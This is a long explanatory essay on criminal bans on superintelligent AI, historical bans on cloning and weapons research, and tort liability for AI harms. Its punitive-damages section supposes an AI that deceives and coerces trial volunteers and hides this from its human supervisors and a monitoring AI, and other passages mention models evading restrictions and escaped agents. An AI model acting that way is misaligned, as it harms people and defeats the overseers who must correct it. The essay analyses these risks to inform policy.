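The main objection to the US bill is that it would outlaw models that people already use. The magazine Reason bases this argument on the sponsors' warning, when they introduced the bill, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Reason also cites a November estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of the use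 of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether this amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that can automate it.

The sponsors might reply that they do want to stop today's most advanced work. They cite past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, and they present the bill as a way to make the companies keep those promises. According to Roll Call, Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the prospect of medical breakthroughs.

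This reply works for the pause, which has a clear threshold and is meant to end. It works less well for the ban on precursor traits, which, as Reason and Roll Call describe it, has no computing threshold or end date. If the best current models already have a banned trait, a charter from the new department would be of little use to their developers. One possible solution is in the sponsors' summary, which has the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That would suit a skill such as designing pathogens, which a developer can try to remove by filtering the training data. Deception would be much harder to remove, since almost any model that can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel can deceive.

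ControlAI's draft mostly avoids banning existing models, because its precursor offences apply to improving a skill, not to having one. A company could keep selling a model that hacks well, unless the model met the definition of superintelligence, but it couldn't deliberately build one that hacked materially better. General progress in coding and reasoning tends to improve hacking too. ControlAI anticipates this by requiring the prescribed precautions to address abilities likely to produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill. Companies might therefore find it very hard to train better models lawfully.

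The other half of the objection is that developers could not tell in advance what was illegal, which in the United States might also make the law unconstitutional. The phrase "could lead to" is the vaguest part of the US bill, because almost any advance in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. The six listed traits narrow it, but the bill sets no threshold for terms such as "deceive" and "accelerate".

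ControlAI offers a better definition, under which an improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it meaningful on the evidence available at the time. The home secretary may prescribe tests and thresholds as evidence of such an improvement, and must publish the reasoning behind the precautions and review it at least every six months. Developers could measure themselves against the thresholds, but these would not be conclusive, so a lab that stayed below them could still be prosecuted. Making them conclusive would give fairer warning, but it would also encourage labs to train models to score just below the thresholds on the official tests.

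Some critics object for the opposite reason. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), replies in effect in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning shot. A legislature can forbid people to build something that does not exist yet, but proving the crime is difficult. If the law bans only finished superintelligence, prosecutors may have no case until it is too late, and if it bans the abilities that come before, it applies to systems that are already useful. Both bills ban the earlier abilities, which explains most of their breadth.

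### Narrower bans

Legislators can more easily define a crime when the t  ools they ban are made for one harmful purpose. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, made it an offence to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate images of child sexual abuse, with up to five years in prison. The definition depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, so an ordinary image generator is not illegal just because a criminal could misuse it. Prosecutors can often prove the purpose from the training images or from how the seller advertised the tool. This approach would not work for superintelligence, because developers don't build general models to overthrow governments.

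A bill on a narrow subject can still define a broad offence. As introduced, two matching Tennessee bills on companion chatbots, HB 1455 and SB 1493, would have made it a crime to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide or murder. That prohibition is fairly clear, but the bills also covered training an AI to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation or to simulate a human being. Those descriptions fit most general-purpose assistants, whose developers know that users confide in them. The offence was a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. A developer could have faced a longer sentence for training an emotionally supportive chatbot than for building a superintelligent system under the Sanders and Casar bill.

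The European Union's AI Act sets administrative fines, not criminal penalties, for its prohibited practices. These practices include manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and inferring employees' emotions at work, with some exceptions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also applies at a later stage than the British and American bills. It prohibits companies from selling these systems, putting them into service or using them, and it generally exempts research and testing before that point. Regulators can therefore look at what a system does to people rather than predict what it might become. This makes the prohibitions easier to define, but they would not stop a lab from building a dangerous system and keeping it on its own servers.

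## Have criminal bans on dangerous research worked?

Campaigners for an AI ban often point out that governments have banned dangerous technologies before. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives chemical weapons as an example. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, sceptics reply that the record of holding technologies back is mixed. The closest precedents for the AI bills are the bans on cloning people, on editing the genes of future children, and on making biological or nuclear weapons. These bans have led to few prosecutions, which could mean that they deter people, that few people want to do these things anyway, or that offenders don't get caught.

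### Human cloning

Britain banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks after a court found a gap in its law. A 1990 law already required a licence for work on embryos, and the regulator could refuse to license cloning. But on 15 November 2001 the High Court held that the law did not cover embryos made by cell nuclear replacement, in which scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Dolly the sheep was cloned this way. Ministers introduced a bill six days later, and it became law on 4 December. The Department of Health's notes on the Act, *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001), explain that it became an offence to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. The maximum sentence was 10 years.

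This offence is much easier to define than those in the AI bills because it covers one physical step, and a prosecutor does not have to predict what the embryo might become. In 2008 Parliament replaced it with a list of what is allowed. An embryo may be placed in a woman only if it came from a permitted egg and sperm and nobody has altered its DNA or added cells to it. There is an exception for preventing mitochondrial disease. Such a list also covers methods nobody has invented yet, whereas bans on particular techniques can fall behind, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning* explains. It would be much harder to list every permitted kind of general-purpose AI.

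Other countries' cloning bans vary. Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* sets a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison. Germany and France also banned cloning embryos for research, according to *Variations and voids*, a survey of national laws. But in 2004 fewer than 30 of 191 countries had outlawed reproductive cloning, the Center for Public Integrity reported. The US Congress considered several bills after Dolly the sheep was cloned but passed none of them, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, although the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cloning in 1998.

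Criminal law does not seem to be what kept people from cloning babies, since otherwise someone would probably have tried it where it was legal. The Stanford law professor Greely (2020), in *Human reproductive cloning*, knew of no genuine attempt anywhere, although scientists had cloned human embryos by 2013 and Chinese researchers had produced two cloned monkeys from about 80 embryos. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement, moved to the Bahamas after the FDA stopped work at its laboratory in West Virginia. It later announced 14 cloned babies, but it never allowed independent tests, and few people believed it.

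Greely calls the lack of attempts "a real mystery". One reason may be that scientists mainly wanted cloned embryos as a source of patient-matched stem cells, and since 2007 they have been able to make similar cells from skin, without eggs or embryos.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to make twin girls immune to HIV. The authorities opened an investigation after the news came out. The birth of a third child became public only with the court's verdict, according to Rappler.

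China had no specific crime of making gene-edited babies. Guidelines from 2003 forbade implanting edited embryos but set no penalties (Library of Congress, *On Gene Edited Babies*, 2018). A separate rule allowed a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) on the medical institution. Prosecutors instead charged He Jiankui and two colleagues with illegal medical practice. The court said none of them had a doctor's licence (Zhang, *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*, 2019). In December 2019 the court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, or about $430,000 (Xinhua, *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial*, 2019). The trial was secret, and he was also banned for life from reproductive medicine, according to MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui faces three years in prison for CRISPR babies* (2019).

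Prosecutors were lucky that an existing offence fitted. A licensed doctor who did the same would have been harder to convict, and Slabe thinks that no existing offence squarely fits the July 2026 AI incident. China added a specific offence on 1 March 2021, which bans implanting edited or cloned embryos in people or animals and, China Daily reports, can carry up to seven years in prison. Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, still sees problems with enforcement. The experiments are so specialised that evidence is hard to collect, and several agencies share the oversight, which can leave gaps between them.

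It is hard to tell whether the prison sentence deterred anyone. Greely suggests that it may have discouraged some ambitious scientists, or made them more careful about where they work. Several US start-ups have since shown interest in editing embryos. US law prohibits starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but does not outright ban privately funded editing in the laboratory, according to Jewish World Review. A reporter told KQED that one of the start-ups, Preventive, was considering the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Two others closed because of money problems and internal conflict, the Center for Genetics and Society reports, so the law was not the reason.

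Medical demand for embryo editing has also been low. Couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening their embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents who would pass a disorder to every embryo. Demand for enhancement could be much larger, and the bans have not yet had to withstand it. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, a biotech founder said that 99 percent of the people in the room wanted a smarter baby.

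### Biological weapons

In the United States, section 175 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life in prison. In 2001 Congress also made it a crime to possess an agent of a type or amount that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, with a maximum sentence of 10 years. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, and their staff must pass an FBI security check.

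Prosecutors have used section 175 mainly against people who made crude poisons. James Everett Dutschke, a Mississippi man who mailed letters laced with the toxin ricin to President Obama and others, was sentenced to 25 years in prison in 2014. Investigators knew of the crime because the letters arrived. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 were a harder case; the FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax lawfully, had sent them, but he died in 2008 before he was charged.

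The best-known prosecutions of researchers involved no weapon. Thomas Butler, a professor at Texas Tech University, studied plague in patients in Tanzania and brought samples home. In January 2003 he reported that 30 vials were missing, and FBI agents arrived within hours. Butler then said he had accidentally destroyed the vials. The government charged him with 69 counts, most of them about money from drug studies. The appeal judgment, the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America versus Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005), records 47 convictions, of which 44 concerned his research contracts. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and convicted him on only three of the 14 counts related to plague. All three concerned one shipment of samples that he sent back to Tanzania without an export licence.

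According to a critic's summary published by FAS, the trial judge accepted that the shipment had served medical research, had harmed nobody and would have received a permit if Butler had applied. Malakoff reports that the judge sentenced Butler to two years instead of a possible nine. Butler served 19 months, according to Miller's *Supreme Court won't hear Butler case*.

Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, kept bacteria at home for artworks about biotechnology. When his wife died there of heart failure in 2004, the government began to investigate whether he was a terrorist, according to *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges* (Beebe and Herbeck, 2008). Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud, which carried a maximum sentence of 20 years, but never with a weapons offence. The charges concerned how he had obtained $256 worth of harmless bacteria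 from a geneticist, Robert Ferrell, according to CAA's *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008).

In April 2008 a judge dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face", meaning the alleged acts would not have been a crime even if the government had proved them. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, had already pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour to avoid a long trial, according to Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008).

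These cases show that when officials suspect something terrible but can't prove it, they may prosecute other offenses they find. An AI lab suspected of building superintelligence could likewise face charges over its export paperwork or its statements to investors. The cases provide little evidence about whether section 175 deters weapon makers.

### Nuclear weapons

No private person is known to have built an atomic weapon, probably more because the material is hard to get than because the Atomic Energy Act sets long sentences for making or possessing one. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant. The government can license the few sites that hold such material and account for it by weight.

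Knowledge is much less of an obstacle. In the 1960s a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. The Act also makes it a crime to pass on secret weapons data, and prosecutors used it against Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist. He had offered to help Venezuela build a bomb, but the Venezuelan official he dealt with was an undercover FBI agent, and in 2015 he was sentenced to five years in prison. Stings like this work when an offender needs a partner, and an AI company that already has chips and staff may not need one.

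### What a low number of cases can hide

A ban may lead to few cases because few people break it or because the authorities rarely notice violations. Suppose they would notice one in ten secret cloning attempts. If 20 people had each tried once, there would still be a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the authorities had noticed none of the attempts.

The known cases suggest that detection is weak. He Jiankui announced his own experiment, Butler reported his own vials missing, and Kurtz came under suspicion because of a death at his home. The cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993. Neighbours complained of the smell, but the authorities did not learn the cause until after the cult's nerve gas attack on the subway in 1995. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after it signed the treaty banning such weapons, and Western governments learned its scale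 mainly from defectors.

A recent Chinese case suggests the same, although it did not involve embryos. A six-year-old girl died in 2025 after an experimental gene-editing treatment, and the lead scientist left her out of the published results. Journalists, not regulators, made the death public in July 2026. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* reports that the hospital had by then paid a modest fine to a local health authority, which had not publicly penalized the scientist.

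Weak detection is probably less of a problem for cloning bans than for weapons bans. A scientist who cloned a baby would probably want the credit, and a genetic test could confirm the claim. But a company with a forbidden AI model could profit from it in secret, for example by using it to write software or trade shares. A lack of known breaches would therefore be less reassuring for an AI ban than for a cloning ban.

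### Certain or severe punishment

Weak detection also makes a ban less of a deterrent. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much better evidence that the certainty of getting caught deters crime than that the severity of the sentence does. Putting more police in high-crime places usually reduces crime, but lengthening already long sentences seems to add little deterrence. One study in the review compared young people in Florida just before and just after they turned 18, when the expected punishment rises sharply, and found that their offending barely fell.

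Later research mostly supports this. Chalfin and McCrary, in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found consistent evidence that police reduce crime and weaker evidence that longer sentences do. But making punishment more certain does not always work. A programme in Hawaii that briefly jailed people on probation almost every time they broke a rule seemed to reduce reoffending, but a larger trial at four sites on the US mainland, published in 2016, found no such benefit overall.

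This research mostly concerns thieves, drug users and violent offenders, who often act on impulse. AI executives have lawyers and time to think, so a long sentence may deter them more, but only if they believe they will be caught. If Nagin is right, a government would deter more by paying for inspections of data centres than by raising the maximum sentence from 20 years to life.

### Companies rarely go to trial

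Large companies would be the most likely defendants under an AI ban, and prosecutors treat them differently from individuals. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company pays a penalty, cooperates and reforms. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file charges.

Criminal courts convict mostly small companies. The US Sentencing Commission counted almost 5,000 organisations sentenced in federal courts between 1992 and 2021, and about 70% had fewer than 50 employees. Large companies more often settle. In *Too Big to Jail* (2014), the law professor Brandon Garrett found about 250 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2012, and prosecutors charged individual employees in only about a third of those cases.

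Boeing avoided a criminal conviction over its 737 MAX after two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to defer a charge of deceiving safety officials about the plane. Prosecutors charged one employee, a pilot, and a jury acquitted him. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, but a judge rejected the plea deal that followed. The department settled with Boeing again in 2025, and the judge dismissed the case.

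Prosecutors have reasons to settle. When a court convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, the firm collapsed and thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. The US AI bill's "corporate death penalty" would cause this kind of collapse deliberately, and prosecutors might hesitate to use it against a company whose models hospitals and armed forces rely on. A settlement could still stop the dangerous work if it required the company to delete a model and let inspectors in. But the company might then treat the penalty as a price, which is the problem Cooter described.

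### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

The precedents suggest four conditions that help a ban to hold. Frontier AI meets them less well than most of the banned technologies.

| Condition | Cloning and embryo editing | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small demand | Yes, so far | Yes, apart from some states and terrorists | Yes, apart from some states | No |
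| Visible inputs | Partly: clinics, eggs and a pregnancy | No: a small sample can grow | Yes: plutonium or enriched uranium | Partly: large data centres, but not copied weights |
| Professional consensus | Strong, with some dissent | Strong | Strong against private possession | Weak |
| Substitutes | Yes: skin-derived stem cells and embryo screening | Yes, for peaceful research | Yes, for energy | For some uses |

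The biggest difference between human cloning and AI is demand. Almost nobody could make money from a cloned child, while customers already pay for AI models and would pay more for better ones. Governments also want them for defence. An AI ban would therefore have to hold back work that many people are eager to do, which was not true of the cloning bans.

AI is more like nuclear weapons in the inputs it needs, because the largest training runs require specialised chips in big buildings. But companies buy AI chips for many lawful purposes, whereas weapons-grade uranium has so few civilian uses that unlicensed possession is suspicious in itself. Private suppliers may be able to help by limiting how customers use their products. The Broad Institute, which licenses advanced gene-editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using the tools to change human heredity. Chip makers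 and cloud companies could put similar terms in their contracts.

Biologists' consensus matters partly because it makes colleagues more likely to report a forbidden project and makes working on one bad for a career. Scientific academies have largely agreed that embryo editing is not ready for use in pregnancies. Greely notes that Shoukhrat Mitalipov, whose team first cloned human embryos, did not try to start a pregnancy with them. AI researchers have no such consensus. Some want to ban superintelligence, while others hope to build it. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers could partly make up for the lack of consensus, but they would have to work in companies where many employees consider the project worthwhile.

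Substitutes made the cloning bans easier to obey, because researchers lost little of what they wanted. A specialised AI model for finding drugs or forecasting the weather could likewise replace some uses of a more general system, but it could not replace a general model that writes software, answers questions and runs a business's accounts. The substitute would also have to remain legal, and the US bill might ban a drug-discovery model because it could also help to design a biological weapon.

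## Can damages suits make AI developers more careful?

Prosecutors have brought few cases under the bans on cloning and weapons research, but many people who say AI has hurt them are suing. On 1 December 2026 OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The best-known suits concern chatbots and suicide. Courts would start from the same tort rules if a hacking agent or an engineered virus caused harm, so these suits give some idea of how a claim over a larger accident might go.

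### What a plaintiff must prove

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused a loss the law compensates. Carelessness is hard to prove in a field with few settled practices. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, one of the few AI cases to reach judgment, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the host had no evidence that the company had been less careful than a reasonable developer.

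Negligence law also gives developers little reason to invent better safeguards. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) points out that reasonable care requires only well-established precautions, and that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be a manufacturing flaw in a single item, an unsafe design, or inadequate warnings. Liability is strictest for manufacturing flaws, such as a crack in a bottle. For an unsafe design, many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which brings back much of the argument over whether the maker took enough care. A family might argue,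 for example, that a chatbot should have ended any conversation about methods of suicide. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers truly strict liability a viable path for AI, but observes that tort law has mostly taken a different approach.

Strict liability applies to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. Under the test that many US courts use, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model is uncommon. The risk is harder to establish, because experts disagree about it and the physical harm so far has been small compared with the number of users.

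A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that the judge might have to decide this separately for the company that trained a model, the one that customised it and the one that sold it. A company whose work was not judged abnormally dangerous would be liable only for negligence. In most states a victim could collect the full damages from any one of the liable companies, and that company could then seek contributions from the others.

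### Where AI claims stall

People whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally have a duty to take care. But people usually have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, as a psychotherapist has with a patient. A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University depends on this distinction. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, and so accuses OpenAI of helping to create the danger. OpenAI replies that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

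The plaintiff must also prove causation. This means showing that the injury would not have happened without the developer's carelessness or the defect, which is difficult if a bomb-maker could have found the same instructions in a library. The link must also be close enough, and another person's deliberate crime can break it. Courts have traditionally held that suicide can break it too, with exceptions. A crime is less likely to break the link if the developer should have guarded against that crime. Frontier developers test their models for hacking and weapons skills and often publish the results, which makes it hard for them to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

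Some effects of a developer's actions are too remote for any plausible liability rule to cover. Weil imagines that Meta openly releases a model, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead. If that system caused an accident, Meta might have contributed to it, but no court would make Meta pay.

Product liability also requires a product, and customers use most AI models as a service over the internet. McCarty (2026), in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, notes that software sold this way has typically faced less liability than products. Courts also distinguish a product from the ideas it conveys. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a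 product, although it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. A chatbot that recommends a poisonous mushroom resembles both the encyclopedia and the faulty software.

Negligence law usually does not compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued over the customers they had lost, and the California Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. If escaped AI agents shut down a payment network for a day, shops' claims for lost sales would probably fail for the same reason. The network's owner would have a better claim, though courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. Much of the harm from a large cyberattack could therefore go uncompensated, and the developer would have less reason to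 prevent it.

### The chatbot cases

The most important US ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

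In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. She accepted that the company could owe a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech.

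Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Her ruling does not bind other judges. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence on causation, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling that the app was a product.

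*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions about a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in San Francisco that August for negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

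Neither the Raines' suit nor the later ones appear to have reached a verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families who were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. One is the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose case is among three negligence suits that Tech Justice Law (2026) announced in October. Other plaintiffs allege physical harm from bad advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to come off her medication before she died. This claim may be easier to prove, because a court can compare the schedule with standard medical practice.

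Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August.

The suits may already have made companies more careful. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations before it settled. But journalists, regulators and legislators were pressing for the same changes, so the lawsuits' contribution is unclear. Tort law is also better suited to these harms than to a catastrophe, because they leave an identifiable victim and a written record of the model's output.

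### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes a way to make developers pay for risking catastrophes so large that no court could collect full damages for them. After a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the developer would be strictly liable for the actual harm and would also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

Suppose an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. But a system that deceives its supervisors might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. Weil supposes that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe causing $1 trillion in harm. The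 expected harm is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

This calculation treats the smaller accident as certain. If it had only a 10% chance of happening, the developer would escape nine times out of ten, and a $2 billion award would make it expect to pay only $200 million. The award has to be ten times larger:

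$2 billion ÷ 0.1 = $20 billion

Each participant would then get $200 million. Shavell's rule for injurers who often escape suit works in the same way.

Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected harm that is too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total ordinary damages that the developer, when it deployed the system, could have expected to pay. In the example with a 10% chance, C_T is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, and a tenth of $2 billion is $200 million.

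The last part of the formula directs more money to the accidents that reveal most about the catastrophic risk. E_P is an elasticity that measures how much the precautions that prevent this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the injuries would halve that risk, E_P is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average elasticity across all the injuries the system might cause. Suppose deception has an elasticity of 1, ordinary dosing mistakes have an elasticity of 0.2, and each accounts for half of the expected damages. E_A is then 0.6, so a deceived participant gets about 1.7 times the basic award and the victim of a dosing mistake gets a third of it.

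Without this adjustment, developers might prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger. For example, they could train a model never to lie to trial volunteers, but it would still deceive its supervisors when the stakes were high. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that the problem is real and says the elasticity should therefore carry heavy weight.

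### Can courts make the formula work?

Critics object that N is a guess. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% and another at 2%, the award in the 10% case could range from $2 billion to $200 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury knows how a particular system failed. Weil adds that juries' estimates can be inaccurate as long as they aren't systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

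That reply is persuasive for random errors, but juries may well err in one direction. They would hear these cases only after an accident, when a disaster can look more likely than it did beforehand. For this reason, Weil warns against reading too much into the accident. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of warning signs and a fixed formula that would raise damages for each one a system displayed. Weil considers the items too vague for that and the equal weights arbitrary, but says legislators could enact a formula if someone found one that was easier to apply.

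Existing limits on punitive damages are a harder obstacle. Courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove after an AI accident. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The US Constitution also limits awards, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would be valid. The $20 billion award is 2,000 times the participants' $10 million. A nine-to-one limit would cap their punitive damages at $90 million. With a 10% chance of an accident, the developer would then expect to pay $9 million in punitive damages for creating $2 billion of risk.

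Weil says that some precedents support higher multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, and several justices considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that juries may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include almost everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe. A state can change its own rules on malice but can't waive these federal limits, so Weil's plan probably works only if the Supreme Court treats catastrophic risk differently from ordinary harm to people outside the lawsuit.

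The developer may also be unable to pay, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve. A company with $100 billion could pay the $20 billion award. But if the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the award would have to be $200 billion. Once the chance falls below 2%, the award exceeds what this company has, and the scheme no longer works fully. Weil acknowledges that liability works badly if such warning shots are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are.

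In an earlier article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law a smaller role than Weil does and worried that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its benefits, and that the government can subsidise AI work with wide public benefits. This depends on the subsidies going to the right projects. Otherwise, a developer that bears all the harm but captures only part of the benefit could abandon a worthwhile project.

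### Insurance and the nuclear model

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer could deploy the model only after getting enough cover from an insurer or the money from investors. This would help with overconfident developers, because a more cautious company would have to agree with them about the risk.

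Insurance limits are a problem. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, roughly the value that US regulators would put on 1,000 lives. That limit is half of the $20 billion award in the example. California and New York also forbid insurers to cover punitive damages, so those states would have to change their laws before insurance could support the whole scheme.

The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a US nuclear plant must carry private insurance, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors in the country, the total comes to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay victims more. The Supreme Court upheld this cap in 1978. In a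 serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the public bears any loss above $16 billion without charging a premium. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion. The subsidy's size depends on how likely such accidents are. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at more than $20 million a year per reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Defenders reply that bankruptcy would limit an operator's payments anyway, and that the pool gives victims more than most operators could pay alone.

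*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes a similar bargain for AI. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for defined "Critical AI Occurrences", and victims could not sue anyone else, such as the company that deployed the model. Insurers would then know their maximum loss and would not have to cover several companies for the same accident, so they could offer more cover for a lower premium.

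Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so liability there mainly has to compensate victims. Nobody can write equivalent rules for frontier AI, and Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes so that they have a reason to find out how to prevent them. A cap on liability would remove that reason for any harm above the cap. This would weaken the incentive only slightly if the cap is close to what the developer could pay anyway, but greatly if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gets a cap of $16 billion.

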